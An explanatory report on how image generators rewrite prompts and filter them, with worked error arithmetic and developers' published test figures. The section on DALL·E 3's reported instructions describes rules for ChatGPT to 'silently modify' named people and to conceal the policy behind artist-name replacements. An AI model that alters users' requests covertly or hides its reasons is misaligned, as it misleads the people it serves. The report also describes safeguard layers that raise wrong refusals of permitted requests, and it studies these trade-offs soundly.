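# Automatic prompt rewriting and input safety filters

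## What prompt rewriting and input filters do

In prompt rewriting, a language model changes a user's prompt before it reaches the program that generates an image, a video or a text. An input filter judges the prompt before generation and can block it. Many commercial image and video generators use both. Rewriting began mainly as a way to get better pictures, and filters exist to stop harmful ones, such as sexual images or the likenesses of real people. A filter may receive the original prompt (what the user typed), the rewritten prompt (what the generator will receive, called the revised prompt in some programming interfaces) or both. That choice affects which harmful requests get through and which harmless ones the system refuses.

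### Why rewriting exists

An image generator learns from images paired with captions. A text encoder turns each caption into vectors, which are long rows of numbers, and the generator learns to turn random noise into an image that fits them. People who write captions on the web tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, the colours and the positions of things, so developers have another model write a full paragraph describing every training image. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) describes this method for OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Users still type short requests, which don't match the long descriptions the generator learned from. *VPO* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch for video.

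At Princeton University, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, measured how much this matters. They trained a series of image generators on the same pictures and varied only the share of long captions. Then they tested each one on GenEval, a set of short prompts with a score between 0 and 1 for whether the right objects appear with the right attributes and relations. Each generator received the prompts in several forms: as written, repeated several times in a row, and expanded by a small language model. Part of the results:

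| Long captions in training | Prompts as written | Prompts repeated 12 times | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Repeating a prompt (middle column) adds length but no information, yet it nearly tripled the score of the generator trained only on long captions. It lowered the score of the generator trained only on short captions. Much of the trouble with short prompts is therefore their length. But length cannot explain all of the gain from rewriting, because rewriting also helped the generator trained only on short captions, even though it made the prompts longer. Some of the gain probably comes from what the language model writes. It can spell out relations between objects that a short prompt leaves implicit and that the image generator would otherwise get wrong.

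The figures come from small, low-resolution training runs on a single collection of images, and Zeng and colleagues themselves warn that GenEval may agree poorly with human judgement. The figures are good evidence that the gap exists, but weaker evidence of how much difference an ordinary user would notice.

The Princeton group used only long captions for its finished model, with prompts rewritten at the time of use. A generator built this way depends on its rewriter, so a developer who removed the rewriter to simplify the safety checks would get worse pictures. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* similarly warns customers of Imagen, Google's image generator, that they can switch the rewriter off, but the images may be worse and match the prompt less closely.

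### The four jobs of a rewriter

The Princeton experiment isolates the effect of adding detail. Its instruction to the language model was to expand a short prompt into a descriptive paragraph and keep every item mentioned, with nothing about safety. Developers often call rewriting "enhancement" when it is meant to improve the output in this way. In an example published by Google Cloud, a user asks in 18 words for a Van Gogh-style oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The rewriter returns well over a hundred words, adding a bow tie, swirling brushstrokes and a dramatic shadow. It returns a different text for each of the two images requested, so one original prompt can have several rewritten versions.

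Even rewriting a prompt to improve the result involves interpretation. *Image generation*, OpenAI's documentation of its image tool for developers, explains that the company's main chat model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance". The sample request is for a cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt gives it to the otter and makes both animals cute and friendly.

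A rewriter may also translate the request. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, DALL-E 3's instructions had ChatGPT translate every non-English request into English first. The outlet noted that translation can introduce inaccuracies even with single words, so the prompt may differ from the request before the rewriter adds anything.

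The third job is to remove content that the service does not allow. *Prompt transformation*, Microsoft's documentation of rewriting on Azure, describes built-in guidance meant to reduce requests for trademarked characters, public figures, and sexual, hateful or violent material. A rewriter with such guidance might replace a politician's name with "a middle-aged man in a suit". In this report, "softening" means any fall in harmfulness caused by rewriting, whether or not anyone intended it. A rewriter with no safety instruction may still soften a prompt by using milder words.

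Finally, a rewriter may add attributes that the user did not ask for, most often the sex or ethnicity of the people shown. This resembles adding detail, but its purpose is to change a pattern across thousands of images. For example, if a generator draws nearly every doctor as a white man, a developer may want to change that pattern even though no single picture is wrong. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes this kind of rewriting for prompts like "A portrait of a veterinarian".

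A developer can have one language model do all four jobs with a single instruction, and the model returns a single paragraph. The paragraph doesn't show which words came from the user, which describe the light, and which the developer wanted for policy reasons, so a filter that receives only the rewritten prompt can't tell them apart.

### The kinds of filter

The simplest input filter is a word list, which blocks any prompt that contains a listed term. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky prompts for image generators, includes such a filter, with a separate list for each of 14 categories. The list for logos has 440 entries and the list for political figures has 202, while the lists for bloody content, weapons and drug crimes have 20 each. Word lists work well for names because someone can write most of them down. Violence has no comparable set of terms, and words associated with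 it, like "blood" or "knife", also appear in harmless prompts about hospitals and kitchens.

A trained classifier avoids exact matching. Its developers collect prompts with labels such as "safe" and "gore", and fit a model that predicts the label of a new prompt. Many classifiers work on the vectors from a text encoder. *InGuard* (2026) describes one that uses the very vectors that go on to steer the image generator. It first averages them into a single vector:

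$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbf{t}_1 + \mathbf{t}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{t}_n\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{t}_1$ to $\mathbf{t}_n$ are the vectors for the prompt's $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\mathbf{p}$ is their average, excluding any filler tokens that the encoder has marked as padding. A small neural network turns this average into three risk levels, for pornography, gore and protected intellectual property. The system blocks the prompt if the level for pornography or gore is high enough. It doesn't block a prompt for a protected character alone, but can make the generation safer instead. Because the classifier works on the generator's input, in a system with a rewriter it would always classify the rewritten prompt.

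A similarity check uses vectors too, but compares them with stored examples. The operator encodes a set of forbidden concepts as vectors $\mathbf{c}_1, \dots, \mathbf{c}_K$ and measures how closely the prompt's vector $\mathbf{e}$ points in the direction of any of them:

$$s = \max_{k} \frac{\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{c}_k}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{c}_k \rVert}$$

The check blocks the prompt when $s$ exceeds a threshold. The operator can forbid something new by adding a vector, without retraining a classifier. A lower threshold blocks more harmful prompts, but also more harmless ones that lie near one of the vectors.

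The rewriter can also act as a filter by refusing to write a prompt. For example, OpenAI listed refusals by ChatGPT among the safeguards of DALL·E 3. In this setup, one model screens and rewrites the request, using its full wording and perhaps the earlier conversation. The model's decision usually has no score or threshold that an operator could adjust.

An output filter judges the finished image, video or text. Image filters use much the same methods as prompt filters. Q16, one of the filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, encodes the image as a vector, compares it with one learned vector for risky content and another for harmless content, and assigns the label of the closer one. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, also titled *Image generation*, the company filters all prompts and generated images. When it blocks a request, the error message can include the stage that blocked it (input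 or output) and a broad category such as "violence".

### A surgeon at work

Suppose a user types "a surgeon at work". An input filter may check the prompt. The rewriter then either refuses or produces a longer text, which a second input filter may check. The text encoder and the generator turn the text into an image, and an output filter checks the image before the user sees it. Not every service has all of these stages. Microsoft, for example, lists revision first, before content filtering.

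An invented but plausible rewritten prompt, on the pattern of Google's raccoon, would be:

> A photorealistic image shows a South Asian woman surgeon in her forties operating on a patient in a modern hospital. She wears blue scrubs, a cap and a mask, and leans over an open incision, holding a scalpel. There is a little blood on her gloves. Two colleagues pass her instruments under bright overhead lamps. The image has cool tones, a shallow depth of field and a calm, concentrated mood.

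The rewriter has done two of its jobs here. It has added detail, and it has given the surgeon a sex, an age and an ethnicity. There was nothing to translate and nothing to remove. The checks on text now have two quite different objects in front of them:

| Check | Given "a surgeon at work" | Given the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | No match | "Blood" matches a list of gore terms; "scalpel" might match a list of weapons |
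| Trained classifier | Very low risk of gore | Higher risk, which the hospital setting should hold down |
| Similarity check | Far from every forbidden concept | Closer to any stored concept of wounds or cutting |
| Refusal by the rewriter | No ground for refusal | Does not apply, since the rewriter is the source of this text |

How far the classifier's estimate would move depends on how the classifier is built. If it averages vectors, as *InGuard* does, the vector for "blood" is one of seventy or more, although the encoder has already mixed some information about the neighbouring words into each vector. With a word list, one match is enough to trigger the filter, however long the prompt is. The output filter works from the pixels, which show a gloved hand, a blade and an opened body. Unless the developer also passes it the prompt, the picture is the only evidence it has that the scene is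 medical.

If the word list blocks the rewritten prompt because it contains "blood", the system has refused a harmless request, which is called an over-refusal. The rewriter added the word to an unobjectionable prompt, and the user may never see the text that triggered the refusal. The output filter can also cause an over-refusal at the end of the pipeline if it mistakes the operation for an injury.

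A miss is the opposite error, in which a filter lets a harmful request or output through. For example, a second user might ask for a picture of a surgeon mutilating a patient for pleasure, which the service forbids, and receive it. The first user's request could also lead to a miss if the generator emphasized the open incision far more than the text called for and the output filter passed the image.

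The definition covers both requests and outputs, but one can be unsafe when the other is not. For example, the rewriter might soften the second user's prompt into an ordinary operation, and the generator would then draw something harmless. This would be a miss if researchers counted forbidden requests that passed, but not if they counted harmful pictures. OpenAI found this mismatch in practice while labelling training data for an image classifier, when prompts flagged as unsafe could still give safe images. A miss rate therefore means little unless readers know which of the two it counts.

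Misses and over-refusals are both errors in deciding whether to allow or block. The third kind of error, a loss of fidelity, can occur even when every such decision is right. Fidelity is how closely the rewritten prompt or the output matches the request. Suppose the first user wrote "at work" to mean a surgeon at a desk, reviewing scans before an operation, but the picture shows an operating theatre. The picture is harmless and no filter blocked it, so it would count as a success in a tally of misses and over-refusals, although the user did not get what he or she asked for. Measuring fidelity requires comparing the result with the original prompt.

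It is not always clear when an alteration is wrong. The surgeon in the picture has to look like someone, and if the rewriter had left her ethnicity open, the generator would have used its default. An added attribute is an error when it contradicts the prompt, as it would if the user had written "my grandfather, a surgeon, at work" and received a woman of forty. It is also an error when it is applied to the wrong thing. OpenAI reported, for example, that early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes put people into scenes that had none. Some additions fall between these errors and harmless guesses, and two users with the same prompt could reasonably disagree about them.

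A wrongly altered image is also harder to notice than a refusal, which comes with a message. Some services let users check how their prompt was changed. OpenAI returns the revised prompt in a field of its response, and Microsoft did the same for DALL·E 3 until it retired that model in March 2026. Google Cloud returns the rewritten prompt only if the original was shorter than 30 words, so users who describe what they want in the most detail can't check the rewrite.

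## How the order of rewriting and filtering changes the errors

Write $x$ for the original prompt, $r(x)$ for the rewritten prompt and $F$ for the input filter, with $F(x) = 1$ if the filter flags $x$ and $F(x) = 0$ if it doesn't. A developer can combine the rewriter and the filter in four main ways:

| Arrangement | What the service does |
|---|---|
| Check the original | Refuses if $F(x) = 1$; otherwise rewrites and generates |
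| Check the rewrite | Rewrites every prompt; refuses if $F(r(x)) = 1$ |
| Check both | Refuses if $F(x) = 1$ or $F(r(x)) = 1$ |
| Conditional rewriting | Generates from $x$ if $F(x) = 0$; otherwise rewrites, and refuses only if $F(r(x)) = 1$ |

### How each arrangement fails

When a service filters the original prompt, it checks the user's own words before the rewriter can soften them. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3 by running classifiers on the messages between ChatGPT and its users. Filtering first also saves time, because the service doesn't rewrite prompts it refuses. Venice, which runs an image-generation service for developers, warns that rewriting can add up to about 30 seconds to a request.

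When the filter checks only the original prompt $x$, harm gets through if the filter fails to recognise it, perhaps because the user only implied it or wrote in a language that the filter handles badly. Harm can also get through when $x$ is harmless and the rewriter adds something harmful, since nothing checks the rewritten prompt. *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b*, NVIDIA's description of a video generator for training robots, calls this "Prompt Upsampler Toxicity" and lists it among the things the company tests for. The filter might also flag a harmless prompt that lacks context, such as "a photographer shooting a bride at sunset", because of the word "shooting". A rewritten version would probably mention the camera and the wedding, but the filter never receives it.

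A filter that checks the rewritten prompt judges the text that the generator will use. It can catch harmful content that the rewriter adds, and if the rewriter translates every prompt into English, the filter only has to work in English. But if the rewriter softens the wording without changing the scene, the filter may pass text that produces an image the service forbids.

Checking the rewrite can also block a harmless prompt because of a detail that the rewriter added, like the blood on the surgeon's gloves. One user in *Worried about being banned*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wanted pictures of the Egyptian goddess Isis and concluded that the system was treating her name as that of the terrorist group. The user switched to her Egyptian name, Aset, but ChatGPT changed it back to "Isis" in the prompt it sent to DALL·E, and the system blocked the request. The user's account is the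 only evidence for this. In *Dalle3 would not generate image for prompt*, VK (2024) asked Microsoft's Azure for a scene with the goddess Athena on a battlefield, and the error message attributed the refusal to the "revised prompt". This suggests that Azure also checks the rewrite, though Microsoft doesn't explicitly state which text its filter checks.

A service that checks the prompt both before and after rewriting has two chances to catch harmful wording, but also two chances to block a harmless prompt by mistake. NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail* describes this arrangement, with a word list and a language model that check "input prompts and upsampled prompts" ("upsampled" is NVIDIA's term for rewritten). For cosmos-transfer2.5-2b, however, NVIDIA says both checks come before the rewriter and counts the rewriting itself as a further safety step. The order may therefore differ even within one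 product family.

In conditional rewriting, a flagged prompt goes to the rewriter instead of being refused. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, VALOR, which uses the rewritten prompt only if it passes a second check. Harmful content gets through if the filter misses it in the original prompt $x$, because the prompt is then not rewritten, or if it survives both the rewriting and the second check. Few harmless prompts are refused, since the filter would have to flag both the original and the rewrite, but the user may get an image of something they didn't ask for.

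### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful. When the filter checks the original prompt $x$, it blocks 80% of the harmful prompts and 3% of the harmless ones. When it checks the rewritten prompt $r(x)$, it blocks 50% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones, because the rewriter has softened some of the harmful prompts and clarified some of the harmless ones.

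| Arrangement | Harmful prompts blocked (of 200) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Check the original | 160 | 294 |
| Check the rewrite | 100 | 196 |
| Check both, independent errors | 180 | about 484 |
| Check both, complete overlap | 160 | 294 |

Even when the service checks only the original prompt, nearly two thirds of its 454 refusals are of harmless prompts. The filter wrongly flags only 3% of harmless prompts, but there are 49 of them for every harmful one.

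The two rows for checking both texts use the same block rates and differ only in how much the errors on the two texts overlap. The errors are independent if, among harmful prompts, a miss on $x$ does not change the chance of a miss on $r(x)$, and likewise for wrong flags among harmless prompts. In that case the check on $r(x)$ catches half of the 40 harmful prompts that got past the check on $x$, bringing the total caught to 180. It also blocks 2% of the 9,506 harmless prompts that had passed, or about 190 more. The service would refuse between nine and ten more harmless prompts for each additional harmful one it stopped.

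With complete overlap, the filter has already flagged $x$ whenever it flags $r(x)$. Checking the rewrite then changes no decisions, even though this check blocks half of all harmful prompts when tested alone.

### Independent and overlapping errors

Doctors face the same arithmetic when they combine two diagnostic tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call a diagnosis that needs only one positive result the "OR" rule, or "believe the positive". *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives formulas for it. In the terms used here, the share of harmful prompts that the service blocks is

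$$1 - (m_1 m_2 + c)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the filter's miss rates on $x$ and $r(x)$, and $c$ is the covariance of the misses, which measures how far they tend to occur together. In the example $m_1 = 0.2$ and $m_2 = 0.5$. Independent errors mean $c = 0$, so the service blocks 90%, or 180 prompts. Complete overlap means $c = 0.1$, and the share falls to 80%. But $c$ can also be negative. At $c = -0.1$ the check on $r(x)$ catches exactly the prompts that escaped the check on $x$, and the service blocks all 200.

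The same formula works for harmless prompts if $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the rates at which those prompts pass, 0.97 and 0.98. The number of wrong refusals can then be anywhere from 294 to 490. If the errors are independent, it is 484, which is close to the maximum, whereas for harmful prompts the figure for independent errors is in the middle of the range.

Fanshawe and colleagues' account of the OR rule implies that the best second check would wrongly flag the same harmless prompts as the check on $x$ and catch different harmful ones. A filter that handles a topic poorly will probably miss harmful prompts about it in both texts, and one that overreacts to mentions of hospitals or battlefields will tend to flag harmless prompts about them twice. But a rewriter that translates a prompt or spells out an allusion gives the filter another chance to catch harm it missed. *Aggregating multiple test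 results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics, though real results may be correlated. Independence seems especially doubtful when one filter reads two versions of the same request.

### From missed prompts to harmful outputs

So far the example has counted requests. Now suppose that rewriting makes 70% of the harmful prompts that pass harmless, and that the generator draws the remaining 30% as written:

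| Arrangement | Harmful prompts that pass | Miss rate on text | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the original | 40 | 20% | 12 |
| Check the rewrite | 100 | 50% | 30 |
| Check both, independent errors | 20 | 10% | 6 |

The filter's miss rate on text therefore differs from the rate of harmful outputs. When the service checks only the original, the filter misses 20% of harmful prompts, but only 6% of all harmful prompts lead to a harmful picture. The difference comes from the rewriter, so a developer who removed it could see harmful outputs rise from 12 to 40 with no change in the filter. The case for a second check also looks weaker when the developer counts harmful outputs instead of missed prompts. Checking both texts prevents six more harmful pictures than checking only the original, but it causes about 190 more refusals of harmless prompts, or roughly 32 for each picture prevented.

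The table also shows checking the rewrite as the worst choice, a result that depends on applying the same 70% in every row. A good filter should pass a prompt that the rewriter has made harmless. Suppose the rewriter makes 140 of the 200 harmful prompts harmless. The filter still blocks 100 of the rewritten prompts, including 54 of the 60 that are still harmful, so six harmful outputs remain. Checking the rewrite is now better than checking the original, which still gives 12 harmful outputs if softening is equally common among the prompts that the filter missed. Checking the rewrite also refuses fewer harmless prompts. But if the 100 blocked prompts include only 10 of the 60, there are 50 harmful outputs. The filter blocks 50% of rewritten prompts in all three versions, so a developer can't use that rate alone to determine which arrangement is safer.

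Harmless prompts can also produce harmful pictures. According to Zhao and colleagues, a word like "zombie" may be innocent in a prompt but lead to a violent image because of what the generator associates with it. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a system that judges the prompt and image together and changes the prompt if the image is unsafe. One example in the system's instructions pairs a prompt for a cute puppy with a violent picture. NVIDIA calls such cases accidental mishaps and considers them the hardest category to test because there is no fixed method for producing them.

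Harmless prompts that lead to harmful pictures could matter a great deal, because most prompts are harmless. If one in a thousand of the 9,506 harmless prompts that pass the check on $x$ gave a harmful picture, that would add nine or ten harmful outputs to the 12 in the table. Making the filter better at recognizing harmful requests would not remove these outputs, but an output filter might.

### Refusals that become alterations

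With conditional rewriting, the service would rewrite the 294 harmless prompts that it would otherwise refuse. If all of them pass the second check, nobody in this group is refused, but all 294 users may get a picture that differs from what they asked for. If the second check blocks 2% of them, about six users are still refused and 288 get a picture from a changed prompt. Refusals would fall by 98% or more, even though the filter would still wrongly flag the same 294 prompts at the first check.

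Users may be better or worse off, depending on what the rewrite changes. Someone who wanted an image of a surgeon at work probably wouldn't mind losing the blood on the gloves. But a teacher who wanted to show a class what a First World War field hospital was like might get a tidy ward and have to start again. The service could avoid this by showing users the rewritten prompt and asking for approval before generating the image, though this would make it slower to use.

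A service that refuses when the filter flags $x$ stops 160 of the harmful prompts. A service with conditional rewriting tries to make those 160 harmless instead. At the rates used above, 48 would still be harmful after rewriting, and the second check would block half of those, so 24 would reach the generator. The 40 harmful prompts that the filter missed would also reach it, unchanged, because the service rewrites only flagged prompts. That makes up to 64 harmful outputs, compared with 12 for a service that checks the original and rewrites everything that passes.

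The comparison puts conditional rewriting at a disadvantage, since a rewriter instructed to remove harmful content should do better than one that mainly adds detail. But even a perfect rewriter would leave the 40 untouched. To reduce that number, the developer would need to improve the filter on $x$ or rewrite unflagged prompts too. The developer also has to decide what happens when a rewritten prompt fails the second check. The service can refuse or try again, but if it uses the original prompt, it will generate from text the filter has already flagged.

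### A rewriter that answers differently each time

The analysis has treated $r(x)$ as a single text, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and Microsoft calls its own prompt revision "non-deterministic". Blood, for example, may appear in only some rewrites of the surgeon prompt. This randomness doesn't affect refusals if the service checks only the original prompt and the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text. If the service checks the rewrite, a user can submit the same prompt twice and get a refusal the first time and a picture the second. In the error message in *Worried about being banned*, OpenAI attributed the refusal to "image descriptions generated from your prompt" and added that the request might succeed on another try.

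Suppose that the filter blocks a harmless prompt in 10% of independent runs. The chance that it blocks the prompt at least once in five tries is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

If the filter refuses a harmless prompt in 10% of runs, a tester who runs it once will most likely record it as accepted, but about two in five users who request five versions of their picture will get a refusal. The tester would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. Likewise, a harmful prompt that the filter blocks 90% of the time has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries. A low miss rate per attempt therefore gives less protection than it appears to, unless the service limits repeated attempts or reuses its verdict for an identical prompt.

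An average over many prompts does not show this. The 2% of harmless prompts that the filter blocks when it checks the rewrite could be 196 prompts that it blocks every time, or 1,960 that it blocks one time in ten. A test with one run per prompt would produce about 196 refusals either way. If users submitted each prompt five times, 196 prompts would be refused at least once in the first case and about 800 in the second. Users have to reword a prompt that is always blocked, but resubmitting is enough for one that is blocked only occasionally.

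In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much refusals vary in four small text models, without a rewriter. Each model received each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the choices are). Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest.

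Some of these changes were errors by the labelling model, and a text model's refusals are only an analogy for an image service that filters rewritten prompts. The types of prompt affected may be more useful to know than the number of changes. For Llama, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. In 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were that unstable. If image services behave similarly, repeated runs would matter most for borderline material such as characters and logos, and least for plainly harmful requests.

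Google's *Generate deterministic images* explains how developers can set a seed so that Imagen returns the same picture every time for the same request. This makes a result reproducible, but a tester who repeats one seed doesn't learn what users with other seeds will get.

### What only measurement can supply

The example assumes that every prompt is either harmful or harmless and that everyone agrees which. It counts all harmful outputs as equally bad, leaves out the output filter, and uses the same filter with the same threshold for both texts. It also assumes that users don't change their behaviour, but people reword refused prompts, and some who want forbidden pictures learn what passes the filter. The totals also depend on the share of harmful prompts. If 20 of the 10,000 prompts were harmful instead of 200, checking both texts would prevent less than one additional harmful output but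 still cause about the same number of wrong refusals.

The block rates, the overlap between errors and the share of prompts that are still harmful after rewriting can only be found by measurement. A researcher would have to run each prompt through the whole system several times, recording $x$, $r(x)$, the filter's verdict on both and the picture. The same prompts would have to be used throughout, because block rates from two separate sets would not reveal the overlap. The researcher would also have to measure fidelity, because the filter's verdicts and a count of harmful outputs would not show how many of the 294 alterations the users would accept.

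A developer's ordinary logs are a poor substitute because, if the service refuses flagged prompts before rewriting them, the logs contain no verdict on $r(x)$ for those prompts. Fanshawe and colleagues warn of the same problem in medicine, where estimates are generally biased if doctors give a second test only to some patients and the analysis ignores this. With complete overlap, the logs would show the check on $r(x)$ catching no harmful prompts, and the developer might conclude that the check was useless, even though it would stop 100 of the 200 harmful prompts if it were the only one.

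## What developers say about their own systems

Developers' documents describe how a system is supposed to work, and some include test results. Outsiders see only the prompt, the picture and perhaps a rewritten prompt or an error message, so these documents are the main evidence of the order in which rewriting and filtering happen. They are much weaker evidence of how well the arrangement works. Most published figures come from deliberately difficult prompts and cover all the safeguards together, so the rewriter's contribution is unknown.

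### DALL·E 3 in 2023

OpenAI explained its rewriter at some length in its system card (a report on a product's risks and safeguards) for DALL·E 3. OpenAI lists five safeguards around the generator:

1. ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt.
2. Classifiers checked the messages between ChatGPT and the user, and the system refused prompts that broke the rules.
3. Word lists covered several categories of forbidden terms, based partly on experience with DALL·E 2 and on results from early users.
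4. ChatGPT rewrote the request.
5. Classifiers checked the finished image and could block it.

OpenAI doesn't state which text the word lists applied to. This could matter a great deal for names, because the rewriter's tasks included removing the names of public figures. A list of names would match little in the rewritten prompt, even when the user had typed a public figure's name.

The rewriter was also supposed to describe branded objects in generic terms and to give people specific attributes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a prompt for LeBron James as a jockey became a prompt for "a professional basketball player as a jockey". But an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a public figure even when the prompt it received named no one. OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT refuse more requests, lengthening the word list and adding an output classifier for public figures.

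The company then tested the system on two sets of 500 prompts. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the first set, which asked for public figures directly. With the early version, 2.5% of the images showed a public figure, and with the launch version none did. The second set came from a trial with early users and contained prompts that were likely to produce public figures but asked for them less explicitly. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these prompts, and the image component (which included the output classifier) refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% resulted in a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced images without one. Since 0.7% of 500 is 3.5, OpenAI may have counted images instead of prompts for that figure.

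Any benefit from rewriting should appear in that 36.5%, but some of those prompts might have produced a harmless picture anyway, and OpenAI published no comparison run without the rewriter. It also doesn't report how many of the refused prompts asked for something the service allowed.

OpenAI also used rewriting to vary the people in its pictures, because those in the trial images were mostly white, young and female. It scored several set-ups on how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. These scores have no meaning except relative to each other:

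| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewriter | GPT-4 as second rewriter | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Improved | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with the improved instructions but no second prompt rewriter, citing trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience. It had tested set-ups that followed its guidelines considerably better than the one it released. Outside tests of the released system could not have revealed that OpenAI had passed over these alternatives.

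The company warned that rewriting might change the meaning of a prompt, introduce biases of its own or go against what a user wanted. In one example, rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings. An added attribute could also affect someone else in the picture. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the generator tended to make the violinist next to him Asian too, although the prompt didn't mention her ethnicity. The word "African" didn't have this effect. Comparing the original and rewritten prompts wouldn't reveal this kind of change, because it happens in the generator.

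OpenAI's testers found that harmless wording could sometimes produce forbidden pictures, which the company took as a reason not to rely on input classifiers alone. On a set of 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, the first version of its output classifier for sexual images caught one and the final version caught 50. On another test set, the share of harmless images that the classifier wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to about 10.4%.

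When an image was flagged, the system could submit the same prompt again and have the classifier steer the generator away from sexual content, rather than refuse the request. This could correct the image when a harmless prompt had produced sexual content. OpenAI reported that unwanted sexual or borderline images fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts chosen to provoke them.

### The reported instructions to the rewriter

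The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces what appears to be the instruction ChatGPT received for writing DALL·E 3 prompts. OpenAI had not confirmed the text, but The Decoder considered it genuine because ChatGPT returned the same wording to different accounts.

Two of the reported rules on public figures are hard to reconcile. One barred ChatGPT from creating images of politicians and required it to suggest other ideas. Another required it to "silently modify" descriptions that named or hinted at specific people, even if the user had asked it not to change the prompt. A user who asked for a picture of a politician would probably learn under the first rule that the request was not allowed, but under the second would receive a picture of somebody else, perhaps without an explanation.

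A similar rule covered artists who had worked within the last 100 years. ChatGPT was supposed to replace the artist's name with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and a medium. If the user asked, it was supposed to say that it couldn't refer to the artist, without mentioning the policy. OpenAI's system card instead describes a refusal when a user asks for the style of a living artist. OpenAI may have changed the rule between the two texts or used both measures.

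Other rules required the rewriter to keep the number of people the user had requested, leave memes and the origins of fictional characters alone, and add ethnicity and gender only to descriptions of humans. These rules may have been a response to errors like the one with the potato kings. A language model doesn't follow every line of a long instruction every time, so even a confirmed text would show only what OpenAI wanted from the rewriter, not how often it followed the rules.

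### From DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT Images

OpenAI no longer offers DALL·E 3 to developers. *Create image*, the reference page for OpenAI's image interface, lists the retirement date as 12 May 2026, about two months after Microsoft's. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reported that OpenAI would also retire the DALL·E tool inside ChatGPT at the end of August. According to Notebookcheck, users can still create pictures with the built-in ChatGPT Images. OpenAI now recommends gpt-image-2.6-sunburst and gpt-image-2.6-flare to developers and plans to shut down the older gpt-image-2 in February 2027.

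The design had changed well before then. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presents image generation as built into GPT-4o, which works with both text and images. In principle, a model that generates images itself doesn't need to write a prompt for a separate generator.

OpenAI also tested what the chat model's refusals added to the other safeguards. The company turned thousands of conversations, in which testers had tried to get around the safeguards, into an automated test. OpenAI (2025) ran it with prompt and output blocking only, and again with refusals by the chat model as well:

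| Safeguards | Unsafe outputs | Refusals of permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output blocking | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |

The additional layer removed about a third of the unsafe outputs and more than doubled the wrong refusals. The worked example of checking two texts has the same trade-off, but here a developer measured it on a real system. The rates come from hostile conversations, where permitted requests were probably closer to what the system prohibits than most people's requests are. Wrong refusals may therefore be much rarer in ordinary use.

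The later cards concentrate on checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason its way from a basic prompt to a finished picture. This does some of the work of a rewriter, since the system fills in what the user left out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which a card for version 2.6 has since followed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, doesn't mention rewriting at all. It describes three points at which the system can stop a request:

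- Before the request reaches the image model, a language model judges whether it breaks the rules.
- A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks all text and images that go into the image tool.
- The same safety model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

If the chat model rewrites the request between the first check and the second, the system checks both the original and the rewritten text. OpenAI's developer guide describes an automatic revision, which supports this reading because the revised prompt would then enter the tool. But the system card doesn't connect the two steps, and neither document says explicitly that the safety model receives the revised version.

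OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Some of the results for Sunburst, one of the two models in version 2.5:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

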